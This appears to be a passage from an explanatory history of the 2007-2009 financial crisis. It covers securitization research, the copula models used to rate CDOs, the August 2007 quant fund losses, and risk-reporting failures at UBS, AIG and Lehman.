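Benjamin Keys and co-authors, including Seru and Vig, had looked for more direct evidence that selling loans made lenders careless. According to *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, by their critics Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman, they compared borrowers just above and just below a FICO score of 620. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 pose almost the same risk, but on this account investors followed a rule of thumb and bought loans above 620 much more readily. Among loans that lenders had sold, those just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below. If the borrowers were otherwise alike, lenders must have checked the easily sold loans less carefully.

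This is a clever design, but it depends on the claim that the 620 cutoff came from investors. Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, traced it instead to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines to lenders on screening applicants. A careful check costs about the same for every applicant, so a lender may sensibly check only those below some score this carefully, whether or not it plans to sell the loans. Defaults would then jump at 620 even if nobody sold any mortgages. In data that included loans lenders kept, Bubb and Kaufman found changes in screening at such cutoffs without any change in the chance that a loan would be sold.

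Their reply removes the 620 line as evidence, but selling loans may still have affected lenders. Rajan and colleagues base their results on changes over time and on differences between documented and undocumented loans, so those results do not depend on where the line came from.

### How the agencies modelled a pool

Rating agencies graded a mortgage CDO in two steps, each carried out by a separate group of staff (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014, *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*). One group rated the mortgage securities, using models of loan default much like the one that Rajan and colleagues tested. The other group, which had previously worked on pools of company debt, rated the CDO that held those securities. It made only modest changes to its methods when CDOs began to hold mortgage securities.

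The CDO group needed to estimate how likely it was that many securities would default together. In a companion article, *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (2014), MacKenzie and Spears trace the solution to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who modelled pools of company loans between 1987 and 1991. David Li, a bank modeller trained in actuarial science, later extended the approach from whether borrowers default to when they do. Actuaries had studied the "broken heart" effect, in which one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying. They used a copula, a function that joins the separate probabilities for two people into a probability for both. Li saw that he could treat a company's default like a death, and he applied copulas to credit in papers from 1999 and 2000. Banks and agencies adopted the Gaussian copula, which joins the probabilities using the normal distribution.

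Its simplest form gives each borrower a hidden score X with two parts:

X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both are random draws from a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The borrower defaults if their score, X, falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets so that the chance of default equals the borrower's estimated probability of default, p. The correlation between any two borrowers' scores is ρ (rho). If ρ is zero, each score depends only on the borrower's own luck. If ρ is one, all borrowers have the same score, so those with the same p either all default or all repay.

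Once M is known, the borrowers' defaults are independent, and each one has this probability:

Chance of default, given M = N[(N⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M) ÷ √(1 − ρ)]

N(x) is the chance that a normal draw falls below x, and N⁻¹ reverses that calculation. If p is 5 percent and ρ is 0.3, the chance of default is about 2.5 percent in an average economy, where M is 0. In a bad slump, where M is −2, it rises to about 26 percent.

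For a very large pool of similar loans, Vasicek derived the chance that no more than a share x of them will default:

Chance = N[(√(1 − ρ) × N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) ÷ √ρ]

Suppose a tranche loses money only if more than 20 percent of the loans default. With p still at 5 percent, its chance of a loss is 0.4 percent if ρ is 0.1, 4.3 percent if ρ is 0.3, and 7.5 percent if ρ is 0.6. The average default rate is 5 percent in all three cases, so no one could tell from a long record of average default rates which value of ρ was right.

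The agencies had almost no data from which to estimate ρ for mortgage securities, so they relied largely on judgement. When Standard & Poor's introduced its program CDO Evaluator in November 2001, it set the correlation between two securities backed by the same kind of loan at 0.3, the same as for two companies in the same industry. The program drew 100,000 random scenarios and counted the losses, rather than solving the formula directly. A run took about two and a half minutes on a desktop computer.

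### Two bonds, then four thousand

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the danger with a pool of just two bonds. Each pays $1 or, with a probability of 10 percent, nothing. The arranger sells a junior tranche that loses its $1 if either bond defaults, and a senior tranche that loses its $1 only if both do. The senior tranche's risk depends on p and on the correlation between the two defaults, c:

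Chance that both default = p² + c × p × (1 − p)

If the defaults are independent, c is 0 and the chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If c is 0.2, it is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09, or 2.8 percent. If the bonds always default together, it is 10 percent, and the senior tranche is no safer than a single bond. An investor who wrongly assumes independence when c is 0.2 therefore takes almost three times the expected risk, even with a perfect estimate for each bond. (The correlation between defaults is not the same number as ρ. For bonds like these, a c of 0.2 corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.4.)

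Pooling the tranches again makes the assumption of independence matter more. If the bonds are independent, the junior tranche has a 19 percent chance of default. An arranger can combine it with a junior tranche from another two-bond pool and sell a new senior tranche, which defaults only if both junior tranches do. If the pools are independent, the new tranche's chance of default is 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6 percent, so it looks much safer than the original bonds. If the two junior tranches always default together, the chance is 19 percent, almost twice that of a single bond.

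Coval and colleagues then simulated 40 CDOs, each with 100 bonds. Every bond had a 5 percent chance of default over five years and lost half its value if it defaulted. The correlation between defaults was 0.2 within a CDO and zero between CDOs. In each CDO, the middle tranche bore losses between 6 and 12 percent of the pool, and the senior tranche bore everything above that. They also pooled the 40 middle tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it into tranches at the same points. The table shows the ratings, without plus or minus signs, under the original assumptions and after a change in one of them.

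| Assumption | CDO, middle | CDO, senior | CDO-squared, middle | CDO-squared, senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BBB | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Default risk 7.5% | B | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Default risk 10% | CCC | A | Below the scale | AAA |
| Default risk 12.5% | CC | BBB | Below the scale | B |
| Correlation 0.4 | BB | A | B | AAA |
| Correlation 0.6 | B | BBB | C | AAA |

The middle tranche of the CDO-squared is initially rated AAA but loses half its expected payoff if the default risk of the bonds is 10 percent instead of 5. The senior tranche of an ordinary CDO loses only 0.01 percent of its expected payoff after the same change, though its rating drops. Coval and colleagues chose round numbers that resembled real deals, so the simulation does not measure any actual market. If anything, it understates the risk of the CDO-squared, because it assumes that defaults in one of the 40 pools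 are unrelated to defaults in the others.

Mortgage CDOs held tranches of earlier mortgage pools, so they had the same structure as the CDO-squared in the simulation. Those pools also had a lot in common, including the years when lenders made the loans and often the regions. Structured securities rose from 2.6 percent of CDO collateral in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006.

### Predicted and actual results

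Rating agencies graded these tranches on the same scale as company bonds, which encouraged investors to read the grades the same way. The ten grades in the better half of the scale, known as investment grade, ran from AAA to BBB- and covered annual default rates of only 0.02 to 0.75 percent, according to Fitch estimates reported by Coval and colleagues. The chance of default over ten years was 0.19 percent for a bond rated AAA and 3.74 percent for one rated BBB. To grade a tranche correctly, an agency had to distinguish between risks of a few hundredths of a percent a year, using a model whose most important input was a judgement.

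An index of 20 BBB tranches, all backed by subprime loans from around the start of 2007, once traded at 98.35 cents on the dollar. By August 2008 it traded at about 5 cents, and the average rating of its tranches had fallen to CCC, a grade Fitch assigned a ten-year default risk of 48.5 percent. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14 percent of the tranches it had rated AAA in CDOs backed by mortgages and similar loans. Of 30 AAA tranches from such CDOs that Merrill Lynch sold in 2007, the agencies cut 27 to below investment grade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

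In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz counted more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities in 2007 and 2008. In November 2007, 500 tranches fell by more than ten grades, enough to take a AAA security to junk.

A downgrade is not itself a cash loss, and prices in 2008 partly reflected panic. The tranches below an ordinary AAA mortgage tranche still protected it from losses, whereas a CDO built from BBB tranches could lose nearly all its value once pool losses reached the BBB level. Financial institutions' write-downs, or reductions in the stated value of their assets, are consistent with this difference. Benmelech and Dlugosz list $520 billion of write-downs in the published version of their study, of which $218 billion, or 42 percent, came from CDOs of mortgage and similar securities.

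### Adjustments, fees and a coding error

Adjustments made outside the models also contributed to excessive ratings. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the output of one leading agency's model with the ratings the agency gave to 916 CDOs. The agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its model supported, and the average excess was 12.1 percent in the paper's working version. The deals that did worst in the model received the largest adjustments, and those with the largest adjustments later suffered the most severe downgrades. An experienced manager or better legal protection for investors might have justified some adjustments, but Griffin and Tang found little in the deals' features to explain them.

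Here people used their judgement to overrule a flawed model, and their ratings were less accurate than the model's. The complaint that models had replaced judgement therefore does not fully fit this case.

The rating agencies had a financial reason to give high ratings. The issuer of a security, in practice the bank that arranged it, chose the agencies and paid their fees, while investors used the ratings for free. A bank that disliked a preliminary rating could change the pool of assets or go to another agency. By 2006, rating structured securities brought in 44 percent of Moody's revenue, compared with 32 percent from its traditional business of rating company bonds, according to Coval and colleagues.

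Researchers disagree about how the conflict worked. Under rating shopping, each agency gives its honest view and the issuer hires the most favourable one. Benmelech and Dlugosz found suggestive evidence of this in mortgage CDOs. If rating shopping were the only problem, AAA tranches rated by two agencies should have been safer than those rated by one. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often. The two agencies often disagreed about correlations and the quality of the assets, yet they usually approved AAA tranches of the same size. When a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, an agency tended to adjust its own result upward. This looks more like catering, in which agencies relax their standards to keep the business, and it means that a second rating gave investors little extra protection.

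Moody's also made a programming mistake. In 2006 banks began to sell constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), which used borrowed money to sell default protection on groups of companies and bet more after losses to win the money back. Moody's rated them AAA. According to a 2010 SEC report, a coding error had raised the model's output for some CPDOs by 1.5 to 3.5 grades. An analyst at Moody's discovered the error in early 2007, but a rating committee voted against changing the ratings, partly to protect the firm's reputation. The error was easy to understand and fix, and investors kept relying on the ratings because the people who knew about it chose not to act.

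### What the modellers knew

Some quants, as banks call their mathematical modellers, criticised Li's copula before the crisis, although the 2009 Wired article that made it famous, "The Formula That Killed Wall Street", gave the impression that bankers had trusted it blindly. MacKenzie and Spears interviewed 114 people who worked in or around the market, including 29 quants. Eight of the quants had spoken to them before the crisis, when they had no failure to explain away. Of the five who gave an opinion of the copula, four criticised it, including people who had helped to develop it, and the fifth conceded that it underestimated extreme events.

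Their main complaint was about correlation. In the model, the correlation ρ is a property of the pool, so a single value should reproduce the market prices of all the tranches of a CDO, but it never did. Traders always had to enter a higher correlation for the safest tranche than for the middle ones, a mismatch they called the correlation skew. One quant said that the copula was not a model but "an elaborate interpolation", a way of drawing a smooth line through prices that people already knew.

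Traders kept using the copula model because everybody else did. CDOs differ in so many details that their prices are hard to compare, so traders ran the model backwards to find the correlation that each price implied. Two traders could then agree on a correlation of 12 percent in the evening and work out the price the next morning, after the market had moved. This only worked if both of them used the copula, whatever they thought of it.

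Bonuses gave traders a stronger reason to use the same model as the rest of the market, because accountants and auditors accepted its estimates. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for $100 million and estimates that it is worth $95 million. If the bank's accountants accept that estimate, the trader can record the $5 million profit on the first day, and it counts towards this year's bonus. If they do not, the bank may record only $0.5 million a year, and the trader will probably have left before the ten years end. A service called Totem also let banks compare their valuations each month with the average of their competitors'. One quant told MacKenzie and Spears in January 2007 that the model's most important role was as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

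A trader who used a better model than the copula could have lost money for years, because other firms would have kept setting prices with the copula. The bank's risk controllers also used the copula, so they would have judged the trader's protection against losses inadequate. J.P. Morgan's quants designed the version that became the market standard, but the bank itself at first used something else internally. It switched about a year later because everyone else had adopted the standard version.

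An early warning came in May 2005, when Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to junk. Many hedge funds had sold protection on the lowest tranches of company CDOs and bought it on the middle ones. One large fund apparently began to close its positions, which moved prices against the others, and prices moved further as they tried to get out too. On some days no value of the correlation ρ could reproduce the market's prices, and the standard models stopped working. Several funds and some banks lost heavily, but none failed spectacularly, and the banks were soon using the same models as before. When the models broke down again from 2007, modellers patched them by assuming that lenders recover less from defaults in a bad economy.

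The traders and quants in these interviews worked mostly with company debt. Their losses sometimes reached a billion dollars but did not destroy their banks. Other departments usually handled mortgage CDOs and did much less modelling of their own. Goldman Sachs, a partial exception, estimated the risk of mortgage CDOs from market prices instead of past defaults, which may have helped it get out of subprime in late 2006. MacKenzie and Spears therefore think Li's formula played a small part in the disaster. Standard & Poor's did not adopt a full copula like Li's until December 2005, and MacKenzie and Spears think it mattered far more that the rating agencies used default records from years of rising house prices, split the work between two groups, and treated mortgage securities much like company debt.

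Standard & Poor's let anyone download CDO Evaluator, so an arranger could test a pool before submitting it. Two interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still earn a large AAA tranche. Because investors demand higher yields on securities they consider riskier, such a search picks out the assets whose risk the agency's model is most likely to miss. Access to the model helped arrangers pass the agency's test but gave them no reason to ask whether the mortgages would default together. In February 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model the firm had used, and got a blank stare because the firm had never had its own.

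## The losses of computer-run stock funds in August 2007

Unlike many buyers of mortgage CDOs, quantitative stock funds built their own models and knew them in detail. Even so, in the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful funds suffered record losses on ordinary exchange-traded shares. Their programs worked as designed, but the managers could not see how many other funds held the same shares.

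### Market-neutral funds

A long/short fund buys shares that it expects to do well and shorts shares that it expects to do badly, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. A market-neutral fund buys and shorts equal amounts, so movements of the whole market should roughly cancel out, and the fund earns the difference between the returns of the two groups. In a quantitative fund, a program chooses the shares by ranking hundreds or thousands of them, for example by their price relative to the company's earnings.

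These strategies became less profitable as more money pursued them. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, estimated that one simple strategy's daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007. Funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. In 1998 a fund running this strategy earned 0.57 percent a day with $2 of positions for each dollar of its own capital, and by 2007 it needed almost $9 of positions to earn the same.

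### The losses and Goldman's rescue

The losses began on Tuesday 7 August and grew on Wednesday, although the S&P 500 index rose on both days. On Thursday the index fell by almost 3 percent and the funds lost more money. On Friday many share prices abruptly reversed. According to press reports that Khandani and Lo collected, a main fund at Renaissance Technologies, which had one of the best records in the industry, had lost 8.7 percent since the start of the month. Highbridge Statistical Opportunities had lost 18 percent by Wednesday, and the largest fund at Tykhe Capital had lost about 20 percent.

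Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost about 30 percent in that week, according to Euromoney's *ai market round up goldman rescues goldman*. On Monday 13 August, Goldman Sachs (2007) announced that it and several outside investors were putting $3 billion into the fund, which was then worth about $3.6 billion. The bank blamed the losses on "overlapping trades" and a surge in volatility and correlations. InvestmentNews' *Troubled Goldman fund on upswing* (2007) reported that the fund gained 12 percent in the week after the rescue. Euromoney reported that within three weeks Goldman had made $320 million on the $2 billion it had contributed, but that the fund was still down 20 percent for the year.

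### Twenty-five standard deviations

David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, said the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". For a fund whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.5 percent, a move that large would be a gain or loss of 12.5 percent in a day.

Some commentators took the August 2007 losses to be a once-in-100,000-years event. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* how often losses of different sizes should occur if returns follow the normal distribution. A loss of 5 standard deviations should occur once in about 14,000 years, one of 7 standard deviations once in about 3 billion years, and one of 25 standard deviations once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years.

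Bad luck cannot explain a 25-standard-deviation day. Even a manager who had been 99.9999 percent sure that the model was right should lose that confidence after one such day, because a one-in-a-million chance that the model is wrong is still far larger than the chance of seeing such a day if it is right.

Real markets have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves are more common than the normal distribution implies. Dowd and colleagues argue that even moving the decimal point in the odds by a hundred places would make no practical difference, but some distributions improve the odds by much more. Under a very fat-tailed one, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a loss of 25 standard deviations would occur about once in 300 years. Several in a row would still be almost impossible if each day were independent of the last. Khandani and Lo conclude that either the tails are extraordinarily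 fat or the standard deviation itself sometimes jumps. Under either explanation, Goldman's remark described a flaw in how it measured risk.

The error had practical consequences. *The Liquidity Crunch in Quant Equities* (Daniel, 2007), a presentation from Goldman's asset management arm, reports that the Goldman fund held enough cash to survive a 30 percent loss, which its managers regarded as a 10-standard-deviation month. The fund had opened in May 2003, so it had only four years of its own results. A longer history might not have helped much. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of treating finance like physics, argues that even unlimited past data cannot remove this kind of uncertainty, because markets and the economy keep changing.

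### Simulating a fund from public prices

Khandani and Lo, both then at MIT, had no access to the funds' holdings. Instead they used public share prices to simulate a strategy that a quantitative fund might run. Each day it buys the previous day's losers and shorts the previous day's winners, betting that prices will partly reverse. The position in each share is:

w(i, t) = −[R(i, t − 1) − R(m, t − 1)] ÷ N

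Here w(i, t) is the weight of share i on day t, R(i, t − 1) is its return on the previous day, R(m, t − 1) is the average return of all the shares that day, and N is the number of shares. A negative weight is a short position. If three shares return +3, 0 and −3 percent, the average return is zero and the weights are −1, 0 and +1 percent, so the strategy shorts $1 of the first share for every $1 it buys of the third. If the first share then falls by 1 percent and the third rises by 1 percent, the strategy makes 2 cents on that pair.

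The pair returns 2 percent on $1 of capital and 8 percent on 25 cents, which is leverage of 8 to 1. Khandani and Lo thought 8 to 1 was realistic for 2007. The table shows their results for about 3,700 US shares.

| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Simulated strategy | Same strategy at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
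| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

From Tuesday to Thursday, the leveraged version of the strategy lost about a quarter of its capital. Friday's rebound is the best evidence that a temporary wave of selling caused the loss. If the strategy had stopped working for some economic reason, there would have been no reason for prices to return to their earlier levels.

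Many managers had reduced their positions by then, by choice or because their lenders required it. A leveraged fund that kept all its positions would have lost 5.5 percent over the week. A fund that halved its positions on Thursday night would have lost almost 15 percent, because it had the full losses but only half of the rebound.

The same simulation showed little sign of stress in August 1998, when LTCM was collapsing. Khandani and Lo suggest that trouble in credit markets could reach stock funds more easily by 2007 because more firms ran both credit and stock strategies, and the stock strategies had grown and used more borrowed money. Their simulated strategy is a crude stand-in for the funds' actual strategies, though. It ignores trading costs and uses only past prices, while many funds also used company accounts and held foreign shares.

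### Five factor portfolios and two waves of selling

In a second paper, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), Khandani and Lo simulated portfolios closer to those many funds held. Each month they ranked the companies in the S&P 1500 index by five measures, or factors. Three of the factors identify cheap shares by comparing the share price with the company's book value, earnings or cash flow. The other two are price momentum, the share's rise over most of the past year, and earnings momentum, the growth of the company's earnings. For each factor, the simulated portfolio bought $1 of shares in the top tenth of companies and shorted $1 of shares in the bottom tenth.

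The three portfolios of cheap shares drifted down from the start of July, while the two momentum portfolios rose. A portfolio can fall without anyone liquidating it, so Khandani and Lo also looked at trading volume. In early August the five rankings explained more than 10 percent of the differences in trading volume between companies, though they had never explained more than 5 percent before July. Trading had become concentrated in the shares that quantitative funds were likely to hold or short.

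The revised version of Khandani and Lo's *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* uses a simulated market maker to date the selling more precisely. Market makers buy when others want to sell and sell when others want to buy. Every five minutes, the simulation bought the tenth of shares that had just fallen most and shorted the tenth that had just risen most. This normally earns a small profit as prices reverse, but it loses money when someone keeps selling the same shares for hours, so its losses reveal sustained selling.

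By running the simulation on different groups of shares, Khandani and Lo identified two unwinds, meaning rapid liquidations of whole portfolios:

- On Wednesday 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m.
- On Monday 6 August, from the opening of the market until 1 p.m.

Both unwinds began with shares in financial companies. The sellers had probably bought shares that were cheap relative to book value and shorted companies with strong earnings momentum. The daily simulation made a profit on that Monday, so the second unwind would not have been visible in closing prices alone.

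On 8 August the simulated market maker lost an average of 0.19 percent on positions held for five minutes and 0.62 percent on those held for an hour. In the first three days of the month it had gained 0.04 to 0.07 percent on its five-minute positions. Many real market makers were hedge funds, which had no duty to keep trading, and Khandani and Lo infer that some withdrew capital. In their summary they say the withdrawal began on 8 August, but in their detailed chronology they place it on 10 August, when the effect of each trade on prices jumped. If the later date is right, the withdrawal came after the worst losses and cannot have caused them.

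The market had already become fragile in July. By one estimate, a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a share's price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. A market maker with enough capital to take positions on 8 or 9 August and hold them for five days would have earned more than 8 percent before trading costs.

### Crowding

Crowding here means that many firms hold the same positions without knowing it. Funds ended up with similar shares partly because they searched the same historical data for patterns and often used the same commercial software to measure risk. In *This Is the End*, Bookstaber (2007) pointed out at the time that some funds also shared a lineage, citing Goldman's Global Alpha fund and the firm AQR, and that there are not many different ways to measure momentum.

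Crowding can hurt a strategy regardless of its merits. Khandani and Lo imagine that several large funds buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If one fund suddenly liquidates, its trades push the odd-numbered shares down and the even-numbered ones up, so the other funds lose money. A fund that buys only shares with prime numbers can lose too, because most of its holdings are odd-numbered.

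Leverage then causes one fund's sale to trigger sales by others. A fund with $1 of capital might own $4 of shares and have shorted another $4. If the shares it owns fall by 1 percent and those it has shorted rise by 1 percent, it loses 8 cents. To return to leverage of 8 to 1, it must cut its positions by 8 percent, selling what it owns and buying back what it has shorted. Both trades push prices further against every fund with the same positions, so the selling reinforces itself.

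Daniel reports that Goldman's managers had seen that quantitative investing was growing, but not how far similar strategies had spread among hedge funds and trading desks. They had some reason to think their own fund was different, because its past correlations with other managers were low and each of its holdings was small and easy to sell. But they could not tell from correlations in normal times what would happen when many funds sold at once. In August, nearly all of Goldman's factors lost money together in the US, Britain, continental Europe and Japan.

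Daniel describes the selling as a prisoner's dilemma. All the funds would have lost less if each had sold slowly, but a fund that expected the others to rush had reason to sell first. Even a manager who recognised the danger could not end it by selling slowly if the others did not.

A manager could inspect every line of the fund's own program and still not learn how many other funds held the same positions, because funds treated their positions as trade secrets. Regulators could not easily find out either. Khandani and Lo noted that no authority had the power to collect the necessary data from hedge funds and their lenders, a gap that LTCM had exposed nine years earlier. The funds' risk models also treated market risk as unaffected by the funds' own trading, a weakness that critics of value at risk had described in 2001.

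Crowding is still hard to measure. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) notes that every purchase is also someone else's sale, so it is not obvious what it means for a trade to be crowded. The paper tests whether orders in the market move with the signals that a given strategy would follow. *Radical Complexity* (2021) similarly defines crowded strategies as those that lead to correlated trades. These methods can detect a popular strategy, but they do not show how much each fund has borrowed or when its lenders will force it to sell.

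### Who sold first

Nobody has publicly established whose sales started the losses. Khandani and Lo call their inferences "indirect, tentative, and speculative" and offer two possibilities. A firm with losses on subprime mortgages may have sold shares to raise cash, because shares were its easiest asset to sell. Or several stock managers may have separately decided to borrow less, without realising how crowded their strategy was.

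Later accounts mostly favour the first explanation. MSCI's *Fast-moving Markets*, using minute-by-minute data, attributes the losses to selling by funds that ran several strategies and needed cash because of stress in mortgage markets. Daniel gives much the same account. The timing fits, because firms were finishing their July valuations in early August and would have been facing their credit losses. But voluntary sales could have produced the same pattern in prices, and neither account identifies the seller. International Business Times' *Goldman pounded by hedge fund rumors* reported rumours at the time that Goldman's own funds were selling, as well as the bank's insistence that Global Alpha was operating as usual.

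The evidence for overlapping portfolios is stronger than the evidence about who sold first. *Trading with the Crowd* (2021), summarising later research, describes overlap as a considerable factor in the losses. In both of Khandani and Lo's scenarios, trouble in credit markets spread to the stock funds, whose programs then passed it on.

In their first paper, Khandani and Lo wrote that some professionals directly involved already knew what had happened. A year later they withdrew that claim because they had come to believe that even those professionals may not have known what the rest of the market was doing.

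## Firms and supervisors lose sight of their exposures, 2007 to 2009

The managers of the stock funds that lost money in August 2007 knew their own positions but not their competitors'. At some of the largest banks, senior managers did not know their own firm's positions. The leaders of the Swiss bank UBS did not realise until the start of that month how much it could lose on US mortgages, although it held about $50 billion of a single type of mortgage security.

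### UBS and the super-senior tranches

Bankers called the top tranche of a CDO "super-senior" because it would lose money only after all the others, including other AAA tranches, had been wiped out. It paid so little interest that few outside investors wanted it. The CDO desk at UBS's investment bank therefore kept the super-senior tranches of its own CDOs, and it bought more from other firms. According to UBS's April 2008 report to its shareholders, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, $20.8 billion of the $50 billion in super-senior tranches came from third parties.

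The desk found these tranches attractive because UBS lent it money cheaply. Every business line borrowed at the same rate, which reflected the bank's AA+ credit rating, and the desk earned the difference between that rate and the interest on the tranches. A difference of 0.1 percentage points, for example, would earn only $1 million a year on $1 billion of tranches, so the trade was worth doing only on a very large scale.

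The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a public summary of an investigation by UBS's regulator, explains how such a large position could be missing from the bank's main risk reports. UBS's risk measures gave too much weight to the AAA rating. The desk also bought protection against the first 2 to 4 percent of losses on many of the tranches. A statistical analysis of past price movements suggested this would cover any loss, so the desk counted the whole position as hedged. Reports to senior managers showed only what remained after subtracting hedged positions, so these tranches did not appear in the totals.

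Suppose the desk holds $1 billion of tranches whose past daily volatility was 0.1 percent. The ten-day VaR at 99 percent confidence is about $7.4 million. Protection against the first 2 percent of losses pays up to $20 million, almost three times as much, so the position looks safe. If the price then falls by 30 percent, the protection covers $20 million of the $300 million loss, and the bank loses the other $280 million on a position that its reports had left out.

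UBS wrote down about $21.7 billion on super-senior tranches, or 43 percent of the $50 billion. This was half of the $42.8 billion that UBS wrote down in 2007 and the first half of 2008. According to the shareholder report, tranches with the thin layer of protection accounted for about 63 percent of the super-senior losses up to the end of 2007.

For some other tranches, UBS bought protection from monoline insurers, companies that specialise in guaranteeing bonds. It judged these insurers mainly by its own internal ratings and did not allow for "wrong-way" risk. An insurer that has guaranteed many CDOs is most likely to fail when CDOs are losing value, which is when the bank needs it to pay.

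### Warnings inside UBS

A limit on the face value of the tranches would have drawn attention to the position regardless of the VaR figure, but most of UBS's business lines had no such limit. The bank approved the thinly hedged trades one at a time, after the desk already had the tranches. In mid-2007 it was preparing a review of this type of business as a whole, which might have led to a cap, but it dropped the review when the market collapsed.

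UBS also lacked other information that could have corrected the VaR figure. Its data systems held too little about the years the underlying loans were made, although loans from 2006 were much worse than earlier ones. Senior managers had no summary of the bank's total subprime positions. In August 2007 UBS had positions of 173.8 billion Swiss francs that would lose money if the US mortgage market fell, and 66.1 billion that would gain. The executive board relied mainly on stress tests, which estimate losses in imagined crises, but their designers had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

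Some UBS employees had noticed part of the problem. The bank's research analysts gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", though they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. Internal auditors examined losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, a unit UBS had set up to invest for clients and itself. They told a risk committee that a AAA tranche of a CDO could deteriorate much more suddenly than an ordinary AAA bond. The committee asked for a "Deep Dive" into whether the investment bank was running similar risks, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. Meanwhile, the bank's CDO and mortgage securities teams were asking for higher risk limits, as the trade magazine Risk reported in *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

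The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for bonuses, or that risk controllers had deliberately ignored such risks. The people it interviewed had an incentive to claim ignorance, but their behaviour supports them. The desk added to its super-senior holdings in the second quarter of 2007, which its managers would probably not have done if they had expected the losses. The regulator nevertheless ruled that UBS had violated the Swiss requirement of proper business conduct.

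In 2008 UBS removed its US mortgage positions from its daily value-at-risk (VaR) calculation, according to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*. The bank said VaR was not an adequate way to measure or control the risk of such illiquid positions. Removing them stopped VaR from understating their risk, but UBS then needed another way to track it.

### AIG and the calls for collateral

AIG took on much the same risk without buying the tranches. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps on super-senior CDO tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put AIG's derivatives exposure to mortgage securities at $79 billion. Many of these contracts required AIG to hand over collateral, usually cash, if the insured tranche fell in price or if the rating agencies downgraded AIG itself.

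Suppose AIG has insured a $1 billion tranche whose market price falls to 70 cents on the dollar. Defaults have not yet cost the tranche anything and may never do so, but the buyer of protection may be able to demand up to $300 million in collateral immediately. AIG gets the collateral back if the price recovers, but it needs enough cash to stay in business until then.

The Commission reported that the subsidiary relied on an actuarial model, which indicated with 99.85 percent confidence that holders of the insured tranches would never suffer real economic losses. The model did not track the tranches' market value, so AIG could not use it to foresee demands for collateral. Goldman Sachs asked for $1.8 billion in collateral in July 2007. Several of AIG's top executives, including the chief risk officer, told the Commission that they had not known about the collateral terms until the demands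 arrived. Even if the model had estimated eventual defaults correctly, AIG could still have run out of cash meeting collateral demands.

Regulators knew less about AIG's exposures than AIG did. Congress had exempted most privately negotiated derivatives from regulation in 2000. As a result, AIG did not have to hold reserves against the protection it sold, and no authority had a complete record of the buyers. In September 2008, officials at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury had only a few days to judge what AIG's failure would do to other firms. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to AIG because it feared that losses would spread through the financial system.

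One proposed remedy is a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and the seller of a contract and collects collateral to protect itself if either fails to pay. *Pretrade and Risk-based Clearing* (Balson and Rausser, 2016) uses AIG's super-senior portfolio from 2005 to 2008 as a case study of how this could work if collateral were based on the contracts' risk. A seller would then have to provide some collateral from the start, and its managers might see the required amount growing well before a crisis.

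### Lehman's records and its clients' assets

Even people with full access to Lehman Brothers' records struggled to use them. Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate the failure, reported in 2010 that Lehman had more than 2,600 software systems and applications, many of them arcane, outdated or non-standard. Lehman also consisted of many separate companies, so a trading partner in any of its 900,000 derivatives contracts had to establish which company had signed the contract before it could tell what its claim was worth.

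Lehman's parent company filed for bankruptcy in New York on 15 September 2008. The same day, its main London company, Lehman Brothers International (Europe), went into administration, the British procedure in which outside administrators take over an insolvent firm. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), a report by bank and securities regulators from seven countries, describes what happened to the hedge funds that kept their securities with the London company.

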